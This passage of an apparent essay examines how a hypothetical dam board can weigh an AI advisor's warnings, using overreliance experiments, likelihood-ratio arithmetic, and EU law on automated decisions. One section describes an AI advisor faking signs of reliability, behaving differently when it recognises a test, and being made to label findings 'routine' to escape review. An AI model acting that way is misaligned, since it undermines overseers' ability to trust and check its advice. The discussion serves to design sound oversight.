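In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Better instructions probably explain part of GPT-4's lead, because the researchers prepared them carefully, while the physicians who used it typed their own. Even so, the physicians with GPT-4 benefited little from a tool that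 could have helped them a lot.

The groups that saw Sonnet's three candidate answers scored slightly lower than Sonnet alone, 61.7% against 65.3%. They corrected the model on about 7% of all questions and gave a wrong answer where it was right on about 11%. In some of those latter cases, the groups weren't overruling a correct answer, because the model that helped them differed from the one they were compared with. The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers also did no better than GPT-4.

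Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better, as we would expect if the case for preemption is right. The dam board therefore risks doing worse than its advisor would alone, because the advisor is far better than the board's members at structural analysis.

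### What helps, and what it costs

Most remedies aim to make people more suspicious of advice, so they can cause underreliance as well as reduce overreliance. As with opposing arguments, the better the advisor is, the more likely a remedy is to lose more correct decisions than it gains. The board might accept that loss if the mistakes people rejected were all-clears for gates about to fail, but it should know how large the loss is.

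In the film experiments, ten-cent rewards and penalties raised the accuracy of people with AI by five to seven percentage points, for example from 10% to 17%. Where people had to ask for the advice, they asked less often, 4.5 to 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.3 to 5.4. The advice was just as bad when money was involved, so the gain must have come from how people used it. Even then, people with AI did much worse than people without it. Raising the stakes may not work for professionals, who usually have strong reasons to be right already. The junior clinicians caught no more false statements when the consequences for the patient were more serious, though their patients were simulated.

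Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designs that make people think before accepting an answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least.

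A first answer is weak protection, though. Six in ten of the analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when Claude disagreed. A first answer can also do harm, because people tend to stick too close to their own first estimate. A board member who writes down 150 tonnes and then moves only a third of the way to a much better figure loses most of the benefit of asking. A written first answer is more useful as a record, because the board can later see how far the advice moved each member.

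**Showing uncertainty.** In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Adding such words is easy, but it works only if the advisor is less sure when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where 50% would mean that stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Many confident answers were therefore wrong, and readers who are less careful when the advisor sounds sure will miss those errors.

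KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues propose having agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but their trial tested neither. Listing alternatives alone is not enough. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying models and 16% on questions about values. Shi and colleagues consider it more promising to show people evidence without the model's verdict, which led to better reliance in an earlier fact-checking study. Evidence gives people something to check, as a verifiable explanation does, but checking takes time, and in Shi and colleagues' own data, spending much longer on a question did not consistently make people more accurate.

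Before choosing a remedy, the board can test whether its members tend to accept wrong advice or reject right advice. It could take old gates whose condition is known, have each member estimate that condition, then show them the advisor's answer and ask again. It would need plenty of cases in which the advisor was wrong, and would count the two kinds of mistake separately. Members who accept nearly every wrong answer might benefit from having to give their own before seeing the advisor's. Any procedure that makes members more suspicious would probably worsen the judgment of those who already reject a fifth of the right answers.

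## How can the factors be combined into one decision?

The dam board can combine the four factors by estimating how much each one changes the odds that the gate is unsafe, then weighing the resulting odds against what it would lose by acting. The procedure below combines parts of the legal tests, the philosophical arguments and the experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Split the technical claim from the value judgement.
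2. Check that the advice bears on the claim and that the advisor has a record on questions of this kind.
3. Estimate the likelihood ratio from that record.
4. Adjust the ratio for consistency and stated reasoning, without counting the same evidence twice.
5. Act, do nothing or pay for an independent check.

### Before the board reads the advice

The technical claim is that the gate will fail in a flood of the certified size, and the value judgement is how much the board should pay to prevent that. Suppose a repair costs 4 million and, if the gate is unsafe, avoids an expected loss of 10 million. That figure already allows for the chance that no such flood comes. Engineers and insurers can estimate part of the 10 million, but the board has to decide how much weight to give the danger to people downstream.

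A repair pays if the probability that the gate is unsafe, multiplied by 10 million, is more than 4 million. The board should therefore act above 40%. It can also work out how strong the advice would have to be:

likelihood ratio needed = odds at which acting pays / odds before the advice

A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and the board started at 1 to 9, so it needs a ratio of 6. The members therefore don't have to settle whether the advisor's ratio is 15 or 20, only whether it is clearly above 6. A board that put the loss at 20 million would act above 20% and need a ratio of only 2.25. The members should set these figures before they see the advisor's answer. Otherwise, those who dislike the repair may lower their estimate of the loss to justify rejecting it.

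### Does the record cover this question?

Under Rule 702, a court keeps unreliable expert testimony from the jury, and the first of Lange's four conditions rules out deference when a question lies outside the system's validated domain. To apply such a test, it helps to make an explicit finding, as Harvard EELP suggests courts do before deferring to an agency. Court opinions often imply that the agency relied on its own experts without finding that it did. The board could likewise state in its minutes which kinds of gate the advisor's record covers before discussing the warning.

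If the advisor has no relevant record, the board should use a ratio of 1, though the warning may still help an inspector decide where to look. If the record is partly relevant, the ratio should be somewhere between 1 and the advisor's ratio on familiar structures. Suppose all the old cases concern canal locks and bridges, and the board has to decide about a spillway gate. The board could look at how well the advisor did on types of structure that were new to it. If it flagged 80% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the sound ones, its ratio on them was 4. That is a better guess for the gate than its ratio on familiar structures, which might be 18.

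### Counting each piece of evidence once

If the advisor's record includes warnings that changed when someone reworded the question, its ratio is an average over steady and unsteady warnings. A steady warning is stronger evidence than the average one, so the board can raise its estimate, in the earlier example from 67% to 76%. But if the record counted only steady warnings, the ratio of 18 already reflects their steadiness, and the board should leave the estimate at 67%.

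Consistency and reasoning can also overlap as evidence. In the earlier examples, a steady warning multiplied the odds by about 1.6, and an engineer who found no error in the explanation multiplied them by 2.25. Applying both takes the estimate from 67% to 88%. The 88% is correct only if the engineer is as good at spotting errors in steady wrong warnings as in other wrong ones. She may not be, because a model that makes the same mistake every time may also produce a convincing explanation for it.

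Suppose she finds nothing wrong with 60% of the steady wrong warnings, compared with 40% of all wrong warnings, and still finds nothing wrong with 90% of the right ones. If she finds nothing wrong with a steady warning, the odds that it is right then go up by a factor of only 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), and the estimate is 83%.

The safest method is to pick out the past warnings that were both steady and free of visible errors, then count how many were right. If there are too few, the board can use only the stronger factor, which here gives 82%, close to the correct figure.

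### Repair, wait or pay for a check

With a ratio of 18, the probability that the gate is unsafe is 67%. A repair costs 4 million and avoids an average loss of 6.7 million, so the board repairs the gate.

If the record comes from other kinds of structure and the ratio is only 4, the probability is 31%. The repair would then avoid an average loss of 3.1 million, which is less than the repair costs. The board should not repair the gate based on the warning alone, but a 31% chance that the gate is unsafe is still worrying.

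An independent check could settle the matter. Suppose an outside engineer can run a load test that finds a fault in 80% of unsafe gates and wrongly reports one in 16% of sound gates. A reported fault has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability that the gate is unsafe from 31% to 69%, so the board repairs it. If the test finds no fault, the probability drops to about 10%, and the board leaves the gate alone.

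The board can estimate the test's value by imagining 1,300 gates, each with a 31% chance of being unsafe. About 400 are unsafe and 900 are sound. Without the test, their owners repair none. With it, they repair 320 unsafe gates and 144 sound ones, spending 1,856 million to avoid losses of 3,200 million. The gain is 1,344 million, or roughly 1 million for each gate tested. The board should pay up to about that much, minus the cost of any extra risk it runs while waiting for the result.

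The ratio of 5 doesn't determine this value by itself. A test that found a fault in only 50% of unsafe gates and 10% of sound ones would have the same ratio but be worth about 650,000, because it would miss more of the unsafe gates. The value also depends on how sure the board already is:

| Advisor's ratio | Chance gate is unsafe | Decision without the test | Chance if test finds a fault | Chance if it finds none | Value of the test |
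|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Leave | 36% | 3% | Nothing |
| 4 | 31% | Leave | 69% | 10% | 1.0 million |
| 18 | 67% | Repair | 91% | 32% | 0.3 million |
| 90 | 91% | Repair | 98% | 70% | Nothing |

A test is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. If the probability starts at 10%, a reported fault would still leave it below 40%, and if it starts at 91%, a clean result would still leave it above 40%, so the test isn't worth buying in either case. If it starts at 67%, a clean result would save the board a repair, so a test that cost 100,000 and took a day would still make sense. These figures assume that the engineer's mistakes are independent of the advisor's. If she bases her test on the advisor's model of the gate, her result is weaker evidence.

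### Fixed rules or case-by-case weighing?

Few organisations could go through these steps for every piece of advice. The alternative is to accept certain kinds of claims by default. For example, the board might send a technician whenever the advisor reports high friction in a hinge, without discussing the report first.

The choice depends largely on cost. There is a limit to how much any review of a piece of advice can be worth:

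most a review can be worth = chance the advice is wrong × cost of wrongly accepting it

If 5% of friction reports are wrong and a wasted visit costs 500, reviewing a report is worth at most 25, which wouldn't cover the cost of having the members read it. Reviewing the warning about the gate is worth up to one-third of 4 million, or about 1.3 million.

Weighing each case separately is more accurate in principle, because it can take account of facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, such as a repaired weld. But it may be less accurate in practice. The board in the earlier example was six times as likely to overrule its advisor when the advisor was wrong as when it was right, and still lost more correct answers than it gained. A rule avoids that loss, but any mistake in the rule recurs every time the same situation arises.

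Rules are more predictable, which helps staff plan and lets people downstream know what will happen after a warning. But predictability also helps anyone who wants advice to pass without scrutiny. If a board never reviewed findings labelled "routine", for example, the company selling the AI advisor would have a reason to make it use that label often, much as agencies have a reason to present policy choices as science.

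The two methods also lead to different errors. People who follow a rule stop checking, and they may not notice that a new version of the advisor has made the rule obsolete. People who weigh each case may reject sound advice on a hunch, approve anything when they are busy, or demand more evidence for a warning than for an all-clear because they don't want to make the repair.

Default rules make most sense for frequent claims where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. The board should be more careful about accepting every "safe" verdict. In the original example, the advisor would call 865 of 1,000 gates safe, and 10 of those would be unsafe. The risk for each verdict is only about 1.2%, but together the ten unsafe gates represent an expected loss of 100 million. Random audits would help only if they were large, since testing 20 of the 865 gates would have about a one in five chance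 of including any of the ten. A default should also be suspended when the developer replaces the model, until the new version has passed the old cases.

### Marks of reliability that an advisor can fake

An AI advisor can learn to show signs of reliability without becoming more reliable, even if nobody intends to deceive. If customers prefer systems that give consistent answers and careful explanations, developers will train for both, and wrong answers will become more consistent and better explained along with the right ones.

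Suppose such training raises the share of wrong warnings that stay steady from 60% to 90%, while the share for right warnings remains at 95%. A steady warning then raises the board's estimate from 67% to only 68%, rather than 76%, so passing the test provides almost no evidence that a warning is right. The test can still expose a bad answer, since a wavering warning lowers the estimate to 50%.

The board should therefore rely most on factors that are hard to fake. An AI system can write a long explanation with almost no effort. A good score on old gates with unpublished outcomes is much harder to fake, because the advisor has to find the right answers, which is the ability the board wants to measure. The score could still mislead if the advisor behaves differently when it recognises a test. A physical test that an unsafe gate would fail is even harder to fake, because nothing the advisor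 writes can change how far the steel bends.

The board should also measure the value of steadiness again in each new version of the advisor, especially if the developer knows that customers look for it.

### Advice that binds in practice

Advice can also be binding in practice even when people are free to reject it. The analysts who chose their AI agent's option 86% of the time could have rejected it every time. In a 2001 case that Harvard EELP cites, a US appeals court objected to a similar habit, holding that an agency gives up its role as a rational decision-maker if it "cedes near-total deference to private parties' estimates" and doesn't use its own judgement.

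The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay their debts, and sends them to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept secret which details it used and how it weighted them. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

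Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, even if the bank appears only to take the score into account. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low.

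Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, so SCHUFA could not settle the matter by describing its scores as mere information for lenders. The judgment covers only decisions about people, but the dam board can also look at how its members use advice instead of how its rules describe it.

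However, the board would need to measure how often it accepts wrong advice, not just how often it follows advice overall. If an advisor is right 99% of the time, a careful board should follow it nearly always, and a board that approved everything unread would have almost the same record. The board can test itself on old cases where the right answer is known. If the members accept 99% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones, the advice is binding in practice.

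Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the problem through system design. Providers of high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, must enable the people who oversee these systems to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output. This is a weak remedy on its own, since a 20-hour course on using AI did not protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial from planted errors.

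The EU has been revising both laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under this proposal, a company could have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In May 2026 another Council draft reworded the article but kept the "right not to be subject to" such decisions (Council of the EU, 2026).

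The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on October 21, 2026. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). In the meantime, Article 22 keeps the wording the CJEU interpreted.

The Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including the one on automation bias, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

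### Recording the reasons

A written record makes it harder for a board to approve advice without thinking about it. For each decision, the board could write down:

- the exact claim, the starting odds and the probability at which it would act;
- the likelihood ratio it used and where that came from;
- any check it ordered, and the result;
- who decided to follow or reject the advice, and why;
- what eventually happened.

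The board should give reasons for following advice as well as for departing from it. If only departures need an explanation, members who are unsure will follow the advice because that is easier.

The claim has to be exact because nobody can tell whether a board departed from vague advice. Harvard EELP mentions a 2013 case in which a US appeals court questioned the Environmental Protection Agency's departure from an expert panel's advice, but accepted it because the panel's recommendation was too imprecise to require a reasoned response. The paper also proposes that agencies certify in the record what scientific capacity they have and whether and how they used it in the decision. Courts could ask for more if the record didn't show this. Similarly, an outside engineer could see from the dam board's record that its ratio of 18 came from bridges.

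Over time, the record also shows how good the board is at overruling its advisor, though this may take years. A board that rejects advice three times a year will have only 30 cases after a decade, and it may never learn whether it was right in some of them. An unsafe gate that the board leaves alone can stand for decades if no large flood comes. One good or bad outcome is also weak evidence of whether a decision was good, since a board that repairs gates with a 67% chance of being unsafe will repair a sound one a third of the time.

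A record can't prove that the written reasons were the real ones. Harvard EELP quotes the law professor Richard Pierce, who says the White House and political appointees dictated a US power-plant rule and the agency's experts then wrote a record to explain it. An AI advisor makes this easier, because it can draft convincing reasons for either decision in seconds. The board can make it harder to justify a decision after the fact by having each member sign and date one estimate before seeing the advice and another afterwards.
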